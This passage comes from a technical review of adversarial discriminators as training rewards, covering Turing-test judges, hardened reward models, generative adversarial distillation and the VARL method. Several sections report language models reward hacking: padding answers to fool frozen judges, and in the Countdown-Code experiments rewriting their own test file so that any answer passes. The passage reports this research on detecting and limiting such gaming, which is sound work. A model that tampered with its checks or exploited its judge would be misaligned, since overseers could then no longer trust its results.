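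The attacks developed much as they had at Microsoft. Early false solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound with one subtle flaw. Provers also needed more and more training to find a false solution that fooled the verifier. This held for verifiers with roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they can't rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause.

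### A second classifier for relevance

To stop the generator from using one pattern for every message, Gao and colleagues added a classifier that had learned to tell a message's real reply from a random human line. The score became the geometric mean of the two classifiers' outputs:

score = √(human-likeness × relevance).

If a stock phrase gets 0.9 for human-likeness but 0.04 for relevance, its score is 0.19. A plain average would have given it 0.47, enough to keep the phrase worth using. Since the same phrase is irrelevant to most messages, the attacker now has to adapt its reply to each one. This may be why the mock-biblical sentence mentions Jesus. The sentence is nonsense, but its religious vocabulary loosely suits a question about why anything exists.

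The relevance classifier would make a poor judge by itself. In 2020 tests by Gao and colleagues, it ranked the real reply above a random line 84% of the time, but ranked the human reply above DialoGPT's only 41% of the time. DialoGPT's replies apparently stay closer to the topic than people's do. A classifier trained with both random and DialoGPT replies as negative examples scored 86% and 88% on the same two comparisons.

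They also varied the attacks by drawing the sampling temperature at random from 0.3, 1, 10 and 100. A word that is 1,000 times as likely as another at temperature 1 is twice as likely at 10 and only 7% more likely at 100, so the attacks range from very predictable replies to nearly random strings of words.

### How the four judges did

Gao and colleagues compared their judge with three others. The supervised judge is the classifier from 2020, with no adversarial training. The ordinary adversarial judge has the relevance classifier but no resets or stored attacks. The third judge has resets and stored attacks but nothing to make the attacks more varied. "Greedy" means the chatbot always picks the most likely next word, and the parrot repeats a line from the conversation.

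| Source of machine replies | Supervised | Ordinary adversarial | Without varied attacks | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot | 97.7% | 81.6% | 55.0% | 96.7% |
| DialoGPT, greedy | 80.7% | 54.4% | 63.2% | 87.7% |
| DialoGPT, sampled | 45.8% | 48.2% | 59.7% | 69.5% |
| Worst adversarial generator | 51.8% | 41.0% | 35.0% | 85.3% |
| GPT-3, greedy | 69.9% | 78.0% | 73.2% | 85.7% |
| GPT-3, sampled | 46.0% | 58.9% | 54.6% | 62.6% |

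Against the worst adversarial generator, the full method performs far better than the other three judges, and both partial versions do worse than the judge with no adversarial training. Leaving out the varied attacks was as harmful as leaving out both the resets and the stored attacks. The comparison can't show how much the resets and the stored attacks each matter, because the ordinary adversarial judge lacks both. It also somewhat favors the full method, which had trained on attacks of this kind. Gao and colleagues don't specify whether all four judges faced the same generators.

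The GPT-3 rows are a better test of whether the judge's robustness carries over to an unfamiliar opponent, which it did to some extent. On greedy replies, the full method scored 8 percentage points higher than the ordinary adversarial judge and 16 higher than the supervised one. On sampled replies, it scored 4 and 17 points higher, but it still picked the machine's reply in more than a third of pairs, so 30 turns of attacks had not made it a reliable detector.

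All four judges were less accurate on GPT-3's sampled replies than on its greedy ones, as expected, since predictable replies are easier to identify as machine-written. The supervised judge did slightly worse than chance even on sampled replies from DialoGPT, the chatbot it had trained on. Its training examples came from a version of DialoGPT restricted to the most likely words, so this looks like the failure that Ippolito and colleagues found in 2019 when they changed a model's sampling method.

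The parrot tests whether a judge relies on relevance alone, since a repeated line is always on topic. The full method caught it 97% of the time. DialoGPT's developers had seen the same behaviour when they rewarded the model for replies that predicted the message. An attacker should also quickly expose weaknesses like the length shortcut that Kannan and Vinyals found in their Smart Reply discriminator.

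These figures are for chatbots from 2019 and 2020 and a judge built on GPT-2, so they don't show how well a detector would do against current models. In 2025, Pagan and colleagues found that newer models were hardest to tell from people when they had no instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests.

### Does a hardened judge make a better reward?

Gao and colleagues tested only detection. They didn't train a chatbot on the finished judge's score and ask people whether it had improved. Better detection doesn't guarantee a better reward, because a detector should keep recognizing every fake it was trained on, while a chatbot's reward should reflect what the chatbot overuses now.

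In the earlier example, people reply "Fine" 50% of the time, "Tiring" 30% and "Don't ask" 20%. Suppose one version of a chatbot always said "Fine", and the current version always says "Don't ask". An ideal discriminator trained only on the current version gives "Fine" a score of 1, so the chatbot may return to that reply. If the discriminator is trained equally on both versions, it gives "Fine" 0.5, "Tiring" 1 and "Don't ask" 0.286, so the chatbot moves on to "Tiring", which neither version used. But if every new version adopts the highest-scoring reply, the mixture of all versions approaches the human one while each version still gives only one reply. Drawing half of the examples from the current chatbot, as the 2016 image system did, should reduce this problem.

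Later experiments tested hardened versions of another kind of judge, the reward model, as rewards. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of replies to predict which reply they would prefer, usually with the same pairwise objective as Gao and colleagues' judge. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained attackers to write replies that one reward model scored highly and a second scored very low, a sign that the first was wrong. One leading reward model gave high scores to replies that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation.

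They added about 1,000 such replies to the training data as rejected examples, retrained the reward model from scratch, and repeated the process once, keeping the earlier attacks. A language model trained against the retrained reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained against an ordinary reward model. But in a simulation where they could measure true quality, its best performance was only slightly higher. The retraining mainly delayed reward hacking and tripled the computation required. Using more than about 1,000 attacks made the results worse, possibly because the attacks were too alike, a concern that also led Gao and colleagues to want variety.

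Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, also found a small benefit from hardening a reward model against several kinds of attack at once and using it to train a chatbot. Another language model judged this chatbot's answers better in 46.3% of comparisons and those of a chatbot trained on the unhardened reward model better in 42.6%, with the rest ties. When training penalized the chatbots more for drifting from the original model, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%.

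Training a reward model to resist one attack often did little against another. Training on word swaps chosen using the model's own gradients cut the success rate of such attacks from 95% to 68%. Swaps suggested by a separate language model still succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99%, although they needed about 76 edits on average instead of 49. Tamber and colleagues allowed attackers up to 512 rounds of edits, which is a lot, but a policy in reinforcement learning also gets many attempts.

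## The method returns for large language models: generative adversarial distillation

Bukharin and colleagues hardened their reward model before training and then froze it, which mainly delayed reward hacking. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, kept retraining the discriminator while the policy learned, as the Stanford team had done in 2017. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), trains a small language model, the student, to answer like OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. The student's reward comes from a discriminator that tells the two models' answers apart. A student with 14 billion parameters matched GPT-5-Chat's scores from an automatic grader. When Ye and colleagues froze the discriminator, the student soon learned to write extremely long answers. A later experiment confirmed that retraining prevents this, but hiding the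 length of the answers from the discriminator worked almost as well.

### From human replies to a teacher's answers

Distillation means training a small model, the student, to behave like a larger one, the teacher. OpenAI gives developers GPT-5-Chat's text but not its word probabilities, so the usual way to distill it is to train the student on its answers by maximum likelihood. Ye and colleagues collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a dataset of conversations between people and chatbots. Their students were open-weight models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

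The discriminator starts as a copy of the student, with an added layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into a single score D. Training lowers the pairwise loss

−log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). This is the objective of Microsoft's Turing test judge, so the ideal score is again log(p/q) plus a constant for each prompt, where p and q are now the probabilities that the teacher and the student give the answer. If the discriminator keeps up with the student, maximizing this reward minimizes the reverse KL divergence from the teacher.

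For the policy-gradient step, Ye and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Like the training of Microsoft's attackers, it takes the average score of a group of answers, here eight, as the baseline, but it also divides by the spread of the scores. Each answer's update is proportional to its advantage:

(its score − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation.

Four answers with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.87, so their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Scores of −99, −98, −97 and −94 give the same advantages, and so do scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06. The student can therefore still learn which of its answers was least bad when the discriminator rates them all far below the teacher's. This removes one cause of the 2017 collapse, when all the rewards fell to nearly zero. But if eight answers score almost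 the same, dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns noise into full-sized updates.

Starting from capable language models also helps. The Stanford generator seldom produced a good reply, whereas most of a modern student's eight answers make sense, so the discriminator has real differences to rank. The target is probably easier to imitate too, because GPT-5-Chat writes in a more consistent style than film characters do. However, a successful student passes as GPT-5-Chat, whereas the goal in the Turing test is to pass as a person.

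Both networks first warm up for one epoch (one pass through the data). The student learns to imitate the teacher's answers, and the discriminator learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. Two adversarial epochs follow. Unlike the Stanford system, GAD makes no likelihood updates in this phase. Only a weak KL penalty (weight 0.001) discourages the student from drifting away from a reference model. Training the largest student took about 30 hours on 16 H100 GPUs.

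### Level with the teacher, according to GPT-4o

For each test prompt, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote an answer and graded both that answer and the student's out of 10. The student's score is its grade as a percentage of the two grades' total, so 50 means it matched GPT-4o. GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7 on the LMSYS test prompts, with answers that averaged 329 tokens (words or pieces of words).

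| Student | Score before | Score after imitation | Score after GAD | Tokens after imitation | Tokens after GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

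The differences are modest. If GPT-4o gave its own answers 8 out of 10, a score of 50.6 would mean a grade of about 8.2 for the student, and 52.1 about 8.7. GAD also did better than imitation on three sets of prompts from other sources, where imitation sometimes lowered the student's score. On one of them, Dolly, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 49.1 before distillation, 48.2 after imitation and 50.4 after GAD.

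Human evaluators agreed with the ranking. In nearly all comparisons with the original student or the imitation-trained one, they preferred GAD's answer more than half the time and the other answer less than 30% of the time. They didn't compare GAD with its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, so the claim that the largest student matches the teacher relies on GPT-4o's judgments.

Length may have influenced GPT-4o's scores, since it was instructed to consider the level of detail and the largest student's answers were a third longer than the teacher's. Ye and colleagues say that GAD preserves the original model's usual answer length, but this student's answers averaged only 322 tokens before training. A good discriminator should have penalized the extra length, since it distinguishes the student from the teacher. For each experiment, they also chose the saved version of the model with the highest GPT-4o score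 among those with answers of acceptable length, but they did not specify the acceptable range. Selecting by GPT-4o's scores favours any trait that GPT-4o rates highly, and the length rule could have excluded versions with a worse length problem.

Further tests varied parts of the method. Without the student's warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.7 instead of 50.8. Without the discriminator's warm-up, it scored 49.0, slightly below imitation, so skipping it cancelled the whole benefit. Replacing the pairwise loss with the usual classification loss from 2014 lowered the 3-billion-parameter student's score from 48.9 to 47.9. In theory the choice of loss shouldn't matter, because the ideal log-odds score under either loss is log(p/q) plus a constant for each prompt, and GRPO subtracts that constant. The pairwise loss must therefore be easier to learn from. Using a discriminator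 at least twice the student's size also gave slightly worse results, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding in translation that a discriminator can be too strong.

Ye and colleagues also ran a toy experiment in which the teacher's probabilities over ten outputs had several peaks, while the student could represent only a single bell curve. Imitation spread the student's probability across all ten outputs, while adversarial training concentrated it on the peaks the student could reach and dropped the rest, as reverse KL does when a model lacks capacity. They present this as an advantage, and for a small model it may be one, because a good copy of some of the teacher's behaviour can be more useful than a poor copy of all of it. But they don't report whether the chat students' higher scores came with less varied answers to the same prompt.

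### Reruns by other teams

If GAD narrows the student's choices, some of its gain could come from less random sampling, an effect Caccia and colleagues found in earlier adversarial networks. Ye and colleagues sampled all models at a temperature of 0.8. In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) always took the most likely next word instead and used a different grader, Qwen2.5-72B. GAD still beat imitation on the LMSYS prompts by 1.4 points for the 3-billion Qwen student and 0.5 for the 3-billion Llama. These margins match the original paper's, so less random sampling can't explain those gains.

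A Llama student with 1 billion parameters, however, scored 42.6 after GAD and 43.0 after imitation. Both methods made a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student worse at mathematics, imitation more so than GAD: it solved 46.4% of a set of problems before distillation, 39.8% after imitation and 44.0% after GAD.

In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) retrained two larger students on the same GPT-5-Chat answers and scored them with three graders. The scores below are averages over four sets of prompts.

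| Grader | Qwen 7 billion, imitation | Qwen 7 billion, GAD | Llama 8 billion, imitation | Llama 8 billion, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 47.0 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 39.2 | 41.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 41.4 | 43.1 |

GAD outscores imitation in every comparison, but for the Qwen student its lead ranges from 0.1 to 1.9 points depending on the grader. The gain seems real but rather small.

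Ma and colleagues also found that the discriminator could pick out the teacher's answer from a new pair 89% of the time on average. The student was therefore far from passing as GPT-5-Chat, even though the two received similar grades. Training still worked because GRPO compares the student's answers only with one another.

The discriminator's accuracy also fell below 50% six times in 748 updates, once to 41%, when it rated the student's new answers above the teacher's more often than not. Ma and colleagues suspected that the discriminator was adapting too much to the latest version of the student and losing the ability to detect earlier faults. They replaced half of each discriminator batch with pairs from roughly the previous 16 updates, while the student still learned only from new answers. This reduced the drops below 50% to one and raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points, often more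 than GAD had gained over imitation.

Cui and colleagues trace another weakness to the pairwise loss. Suppose the teacher's answer scores 2 and two student answers both score 0. The average loss is 0.13. If the student answers score 1 and −1 instead, it rises to 0.18. For a given average student score, the loss is lowest when the discriminator scores all the student's answers the same, but GRPO learns only from the differences between those scores. An ideal discriminator would still give higher scores to answers the teacher might have written, but in practice the loss does little to train the discriminator to separate two answers that are both obviously the student's.

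In about 8.5% of the groups, the spread of scores was less than 15% of the overall spread. Cui and colleagues added a term to the discriminator's loss that keeps the scores in each group apart, and widened the larger gaps before the student's update. The 1.5-billion-parameter student's score rose from 46.1 to 47.4, and its answers shrank from 396 tokens to 336, close to the teacher's 329. Noisy rewards may therefore have caused much of the excess length.

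GAD did worst in mathematics. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to train a 4-billion-parameter student on answers from GPT-5.2. The student's accuracy in four competitions rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points, compared with 18 to 41 for methods in which a language model read and assessed the student's solutions. Those methods are expensive, and one of them was Hong and colleagues' own, but the gap is large. A discriminator can presumably learn what GPT-5.2's solutions look like much more easily than it can learn to judge whether a solution is correct.

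### A frozen discriminator and a co-trained one

Ye and colleagues tested directly whether the discriminator has to keep learning. They trained a student by imitation for one epoch and froze it, then trained a discriminator on its answers for two epochs. They then froze the discriminator and trained the student against it with GRPO. After about 300 steps the student began reward hacking, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, not far below the limit of 1,536. With the co-trained discriminator, training stayed stable for what they describe as thousands of steps. (The two adversarial epochs of their standard schedule come to about 1,600.)

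The frozen discriminator had been trained on student answers about as long as the teacher's, so its training data had no rambling answers labelled as the student's. A co-trained discriminator gets such examples as soon as the student starts to ramble.

This comparison shows answer length throughout training, so the result can't come from how Ye and colleagues chose their final models. But a student could also exploit a discriminator without writing more. Ye and colleagues report no sign of reward hacking with the co-trained discriminator, which seems too generous because students trained with it wrote up to a third more than the teacher. They also don't report results for a frozen discriminator with a stronger KL penalty, the usual protection against this kind of drift.

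Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, ran a similar comparison with a discriminator simple enough to inspect, a logistic classifier that used only eight measurements of each answer, including ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, its topics and its length. The student was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, first trained by imitation on answers from GPT-5.1. The classifier had learned to give longer answers higher scores. When they froze it, the student's answers grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while GPT-5.1's averaged 532. By then the frozen classifier rated the student's answers above GPT-5.1's in about 92% of pairs. When they retrained the classifier regularly, the student's answers stayed near 648 tokens.

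Wiliński and colleagues then removed length from the measurements and repeated both versions. With imitation alone, another language model had preferred the trained student to the original one in 79.0% of comparisons, excluding ties.

| Discriminator's measurements | Frozen | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

When the discriminator's input included length, optimizing against the frozen discriminator undid most of what imitation had achieved. Retraining made little difference once length was removed, so its benefit came almost entirely from closing one loophole, which the researchers could also close by hand once they knew about it. Shimoyama and colleagues had found the same with their booking agent, where a frozen reward and a hand-written penalty for repetition beat co-training. Retraining is more valuable in GAD because the discriminator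 reads the full text, so length can't simply be deleted from its input, and it may have many loopholes that nobody has noticed.

The pattern also appears outside text. *CoRe* (2026) trains a video generator with a reward model that learns alongside it. The gap between the scores of generated and real videos kept growing under a fixed reward but stayed near zero under the co-trained one.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, got results comparable to GAD's without co-training a discriminator. They collected one answer per prompt from the original student and paired it with GPT-5-Chat's. After a short imitation phase, they trained the student by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The scores matched or beat GAD's published ones in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 0.9 points on average, and training a 7-billion-parameter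 student took about 4 hours instead of 40.

Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the rejected answers with new ones partway through training. This lowered the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's score from 49.2 to 48.5 or 47.8, depending on when they did it. They suggest that the newer answers were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's. The case for fresh examples is weaker in DPO than in GRPO, because a DPO student learns from fixed pairs and never tries out new answers to find which ones score well. It therefore has much less opportunity to discover a loophole in a frozen judge than a GRPO student, which can search for one over hundreds of steps.

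### Fixed reward models in learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to turn a language model into an assistant, normally trains the policy against a frozen judge, a reward model that has already learned from people's choices between answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual danger that the score can keep rising while the quality people care about levels off or falls.

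Ye and colleagues present their discriminator as a reward model that avoids this by adapting to the policy. They can retrain it without anyone labeling answers, because the teacher's answer always counts as the better one. Retraining a preference model requires someone to judge the policy's new answers, but a preference model can reward an answer that is better than any in its training data, while a discriminator rewards only resemblance to the teacher.

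The frozen discriminator in the GAD experiment also poorly represents a good RLHF reward model, because it was trained on a single student's answers. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, trained a reward model on answers from a large pool of language models to recognize whether two answers came from the same model. They then adjusted it using human rankings. Using it as the reward raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on 20 benchmarks from 64.5% to 70.5%. Training the discriminator broadly before the policy starts learning may therefore replace some of the retraining, though they didn't compare the two approaches.

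Several teams in 2026 tried to update RLHF reward models during training without collecting human judgments at every step. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* feeds the policy's internal states into the reward model and retrains only a small part of it each round. *The Flip Side of RLHF* improves the reward model using groups of the current policy's own answers. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues first trained a language-model judge on tasks with checkable results. A judge trained on the current policy's answers gave better results than one trained on other answers or a larger one that had only received instructions.

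Updating the judge doesn't guarantee stability in RLHF either. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), the reward model kept learning from new choices made by a simulator instead of people. With earlier algorithms of this type, performance still dropped sharply after some number of batches. The researchers prevented this by slightly changing the policy's update rule. Lowering the learning rate had also prevented the sharp drop, but it made performance somewhat worse.

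*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) keeps the preference model and subtracts penalties from its score. During training, a separate language model searches the policy's answers for new tricks, especially those that training is reinforcing, and describes each one. Later answers that fit a description lose reward, and the system drops a penalty once the policy stops triggering it. This automates what Wiliński and colleagues did by hand when they found the length loophole, but it depends on the language model recognizing the tricks.

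## Adding a correctness check: the VARL experiments

Generative adversarial distillation barely improved performance in mathematics, where a discriminator can easily mistake a wrong answer for a right one. But for many tasks, a program can check the result. Unit tests, for example, run code on sample inputs and compare its outputs with the right ones. Training on a pass or fail from such a verifier makes models more accurate, but the reward leaves out whatever the verifier doesn't measure, such as whether programmers would still recognize their own code.

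Damani and colleagues combined the two signals in a method they call VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning). An output earns the discriminator's score if it passes the check and nothing if it fails. In bug fixing and story writing, VARL improved performance about as much as verifier-only training while keeping the outputs much closer to human ones. In an arithmetic task where the model could tamper with its own test, the VARL-trained model cheated 1% of the time, compared with more than 96% for verifier-only training.

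### Why multiply instead of add

For a prompt x and an output y, the reward is

R = V(y) × D(φ(y), x).

V is 1 if the output passes the verifier and 0 if it fails. D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output came from the examples. φ(y) is the part or description of the output given to the discriminator.

The obvious alternative is to add V and D. With invented scores, the two compare as follows.

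| Output | V | D | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, resembles the examples | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Passes by tampering with the test | 1 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| Wrong, resembles the examples | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Adding the two reward terms gives tampering two-thirds of the reward for an honest solution and twice the reward for an honest failure, so tampering is the best option on problems the model seldom solves. Multiplying the terms gives almost no reward for tampering or for copying the style of the examples without solving the problem, and it requires no weight to balance the terms.

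Tampering still earns slightly more than an honest failure, and this small difference could matter a lot in GRPO, the training method Damani and colleagues used. Suppose seven of a group's eight outputs fail honestly and earn 0, while one tampers and earns 0.02. Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which would give the tampered output an advantage of 2.6, the same as if it had earned the full reward of 1. Damani and colleagues left out the division, so the advantage is only 0.0175. They did this to follow other recent work, not to prevent cheating, but it probably helped.

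The score also has to be positive. If the reward were the log-odds of D, a correct output with D = 0.2 would earn −1.39, while a wrong one would earn zero, and the model would learn to produce wrong outputs.

Damani and colleagues say that the product puts correctness first, which is true of any single output but not of the policy as a whole. The policy's expected reward is its pass rate times the average score of its passing outputs. A policy that passes 70% of the time with an average score of 0.2 earns 0.14, while one that passes 50% of the time with an average of 0.4 earns 0.20. Training can therefore reduce accuracy in exchange for greater resemblance.

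The discriminator trains only on outputs that pass the verifier. Its scores for the others don't matter, since the reward multiplies them by zero. Including failed outputs could also do harm, because the discriminator could easily identify them as the model's by their errors. If half of the model's outputs failed and the discriminator could spot every failure, it would be right 75% of the time without having learned anything about style. Without the failures, it has to find differences that the verifier misses.

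### Fixing bugs without rewriting the program

The bug-fixing data came from RunBugRun, a collection of programs that people submitted to programming competitions. Each example has a problem statement, a faulty Python program, unit tests and a human-corrected version. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 22,000 examples and tested it on 500. The model reasons before it answers, but the discriminator receives only the problem, the faulty program and the finished code. The human examples contain no reasoning, so a discriminator that received the model's reasoning could have immediately identified which answers were the model's.

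VARL raised the share of programs fixed from 50% to 65%, about the same as verifier-only training, but with smaller edits, measured by the number of tokens added or deleted. The VARL model's edits were about as small as those of people, who usually change as little as possible. The verifier-only model tended to rewrite the whole program, despite an instruction in its prompt not to.

In one example, the faulty program had two mistakes: it stored the result of a Python sorting command that returns nothing, and it used the wrong symbol for "to the power of". A model trained on the human fixes by maximum likelihood corrected only the symbol. The verifier-only model replaced the program with a new one, which was also wrong. The VARL model corrected both mistakes and left the rest unchanged.

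Training on the discriminator's score alone also kept edits small, but it didn't improve accuracy. Damani and colleagues suggest that the size of an edit is directly visible in the examples, whereas correctness is only implicit. A discriminator that could recognize correct fixes would have worked as a verifier.

The experiment shows that the discriminator can preserve a human habit that the verifier ignores, in this case keeping edits small. But edit size is easy to compute, so a hand-written penalty for large edits might have worked as well, and Damani and colleagues don't report trying one. A discriminator could in principle pick up many other habits, but they measured only edit size.

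### Stories and what the discriminator reads

No program can check whether a story is good, so the "verifier" for story writing was another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. It compared each generated story with a person's story for the same prompt, and the generated story passed if Gemini preferred it. The experiment therefore tests whether a co-trained discriminator can restrain a policy optimizing against a frozen judge.

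The 25,000 training prompts and human stories came from a Reddit forum for writing exercises. Damani and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the human stories by maximum likelihood, then continued training with the different rewards. To avoid testing with the judge used in training, they had GPT-5.5 compare the finished models' stories with human ones for 200 new prompts. VARL raised the win rate from 2% to 22%. Verifier-only training did slightly better, but its stories were much more alike. More than half of them had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. About 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none of the stories from people or the other methods.

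Maximum likelihood training lowered the win rate. A sample story from the model trained this way gets stuck in a loop, and the hero's heart "swelled with joy" three times. Training on the discriminator's reward alone kept stories close to human ones but raised the win rate only a little.

GPT-5.5 also labelled each story on 15 features, such as genre, tone, pacing and type of ending. By these labels, the VARL stories were more varied than the verifier-only ones and closer to the human distribution. Increasing the KL penalty brought the verifier-only stories somewhat closer to human ones but lowered their win rate, and even the strongest of the three settings didn't bring them as close as VARL did.

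The discriminator compared descriptions of the stories, not the stories themselves. Gemini wrote each description under five headings (plot, characters, coherence, style, and engagement and originality), with at most three sentences per heading. When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator the full text, it relied heavily on length. Story length then swung widely during training, and the stories passed Gemini's comparison less often. Presumably the generator overshot whichever length the discriminator favoured, and retraining the discriminator then reversed its preference.

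Describing the stories removes this shortcut, but it also brings back some of the hand-picked criteria that a learned reward was supposed to replace. Gemini's instructions are to assess whether a story is clichéd, repetitive or flat. These criteria overlap with the 15 features in the evaluation, which include tone, descriptiveness, coherence and originality, so the VARL stories may look more human by these measures than they would by others. Damani and colleagues say they didn't tune the 15 features, but they don't report any human ratings.

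### A test file that the model can rewrite

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task designed to measure reward hacking exactly. The model gets three or four numbers and has to combine them by arithmetic to reach a target. It receives two files, one for its solution and one containing the test, and returns both. It can solve the problem or rewrite the test so that any answer passes. The researchers reward the model using the test file it returns, and measure its true accuracy with the original test.

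Khalifa and colleagues showed that a small share of hacked solutions in the training data can lead a model to cheat. They collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally rewrote the test when it couldn't find an answer, and kept all solutions that passed. About 1.2% of these were hacks. Of eight models trained directly by reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. When trained on the o4-mini solutions before reinforcement learning, several of the other six did too, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking 96% of the time.

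Damani and colleagues also used demonstrations from o4-mini, so the discriminator compared the outputs of two language models rather than those of a model and people. Of these demonstrations, 10% contained hacks. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 15,000 examples, first by maximum likelihood and then with each reward. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as training on the original test, which the model couldn't alter. When asked to make 56 from 2, 29 and 54, the VARL model tried a dozen combinations before it found 54/2 + 29, while the model trained with only the verifier rewrote the test.

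Damani and colleagues got much worse results here when they added the two rewards instead of multiplying them, because a hack still earned the verifier's full point even if the discriminator recognized it. In bug fixing, adding and multiplying gave similar results. Small edits earn a higher score there whether or not the fix is correct, so adding the rewards also encourages the desired behavior.

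#### Why a KL penalty didn't stop the hacking

Damani and colleagues also tried verifier-only training with KL penalty weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. All three runs produced models that hacked more than 96% of the time, compared with 1% for VARL. They explain that the penalty works token by token, and a hacked answer can reuse most of the tokens the starting model would have written.

A rough calculation supports them. If the starting model hacks 1% of the time, a policy that always hacks, but otherwise writes its hacks as the starting model would, has a KL divergence from it of log(1/0.01), or 4.6. At a weight of 0.01, the penalty is 0.046, while going from passing 20% of the time to always passing adds 0.8 to the reward. The weight would have to be about 0.17 for the penalty to cancel that gain. We can therefore conclude little from these results about a much stronger penalty, though one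 that strong might also have prevented the model from learning the arithmetic.

#### The episode near step 30

Under VARL, the hacking rate rose around step 30, then quickly fell back to nearly zero. Damani and colleagues hypothesize that hacks became common enough for the discriminator to recognize them as the model's own, which cut their reward.

The formula for the ideal discriminator, p/(p + q), makes both the rise and the fall in hacking plausible. Suppose all hacks are alike and 10% of the demonstrations are hacks. If 2% of the model's passing outputs are hacks, a hack scores 0.10/0.12, or 0.83, and an honest solution scores 0.90/1.88, or 0.48. The reward then favors hacking because the model hacks less often than o4-mini did. If hacks grow to half of the passing outputs, they score 0.17 and honest solutions score 0.64, so the reward favors honest solutions. This requires hacks to be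 in the discriminator's training data, which they are because they pass the test.

But by the same formula, hacking should have settled near 10%, its share in the demonstrations, and it ended at 1%. Perhaps the model's rewritten tests looked different from o4-mini's, so the discriminator could reject them without rejecting the demonstrations. Old hacks that stayed in the discriminator's training data may also have kept the scores for hacks low. Damani and colleagues don't report how the discriminator scored hacks over time, which would directly test their hypothesis. They also don't report a run with a frozen discriminator, so it isn't clear how much of the protection came from retraining.

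VARL works against reward hacking when the demonstrations mostly show the desired behaviour, but Khalifa and colleagues do not claim that it always prevents hacking. Simpler remedies also worked in this task. When they removed the hacks from the demonstrations before training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and true accuracy reached about 78%. Subtracting a penalty whenever the model altered a file, which a plain file comparison can detect, also worked. Both remedies require somebody to know what cheating looks like, whereas VARL's discriminator had to learn this from examples.

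### Keeping the discriminator in check

Damani and colleagues say that engineering reduced the instability of adversarial training but didn't eliminate it. They chose what the discriminator reads, warmed it up before the generator's first update, and trained it only when its accuracy on the latest outputs was below 80%, to keep it from getting too far ahead of the generator. Yang and colleagues had settled on about the same accuracy for translation in 2017, but only as the discriminator's starting accuracy.

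They also kept old outputs in a replay buffer, much as Gao and colleagues had stored old attacks for their judge. Half of the machine-written examples in each batch came from a queue of the most recent passing outputs, and the other half came from a reservoir, a roughly uniform random sample of every passing output so far. The standard way to keep such a sample uniform is to make each new output less likely to be admitted than the last. A reservoir with room for 1,000 outputs would admit the 10,000th with a probability of 1/10 and drop a random old one to make space.

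The queue keeps the discriminator current, while the reservoir makes the generator more likely to be penalized if it returns to an old trick. Damani and colleagues don't report what happens without the warm-up, the accuracy limit or the buffer, so their experiments don't show which of these mattered.

### A critic in place of the verifier

VARL still needs a verifier. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) replaces the verifier with a trained critic. Its method, RARO, uses a single language model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and answers it. The critic reasons about this answer and an expert's answer to the same question, then either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie.

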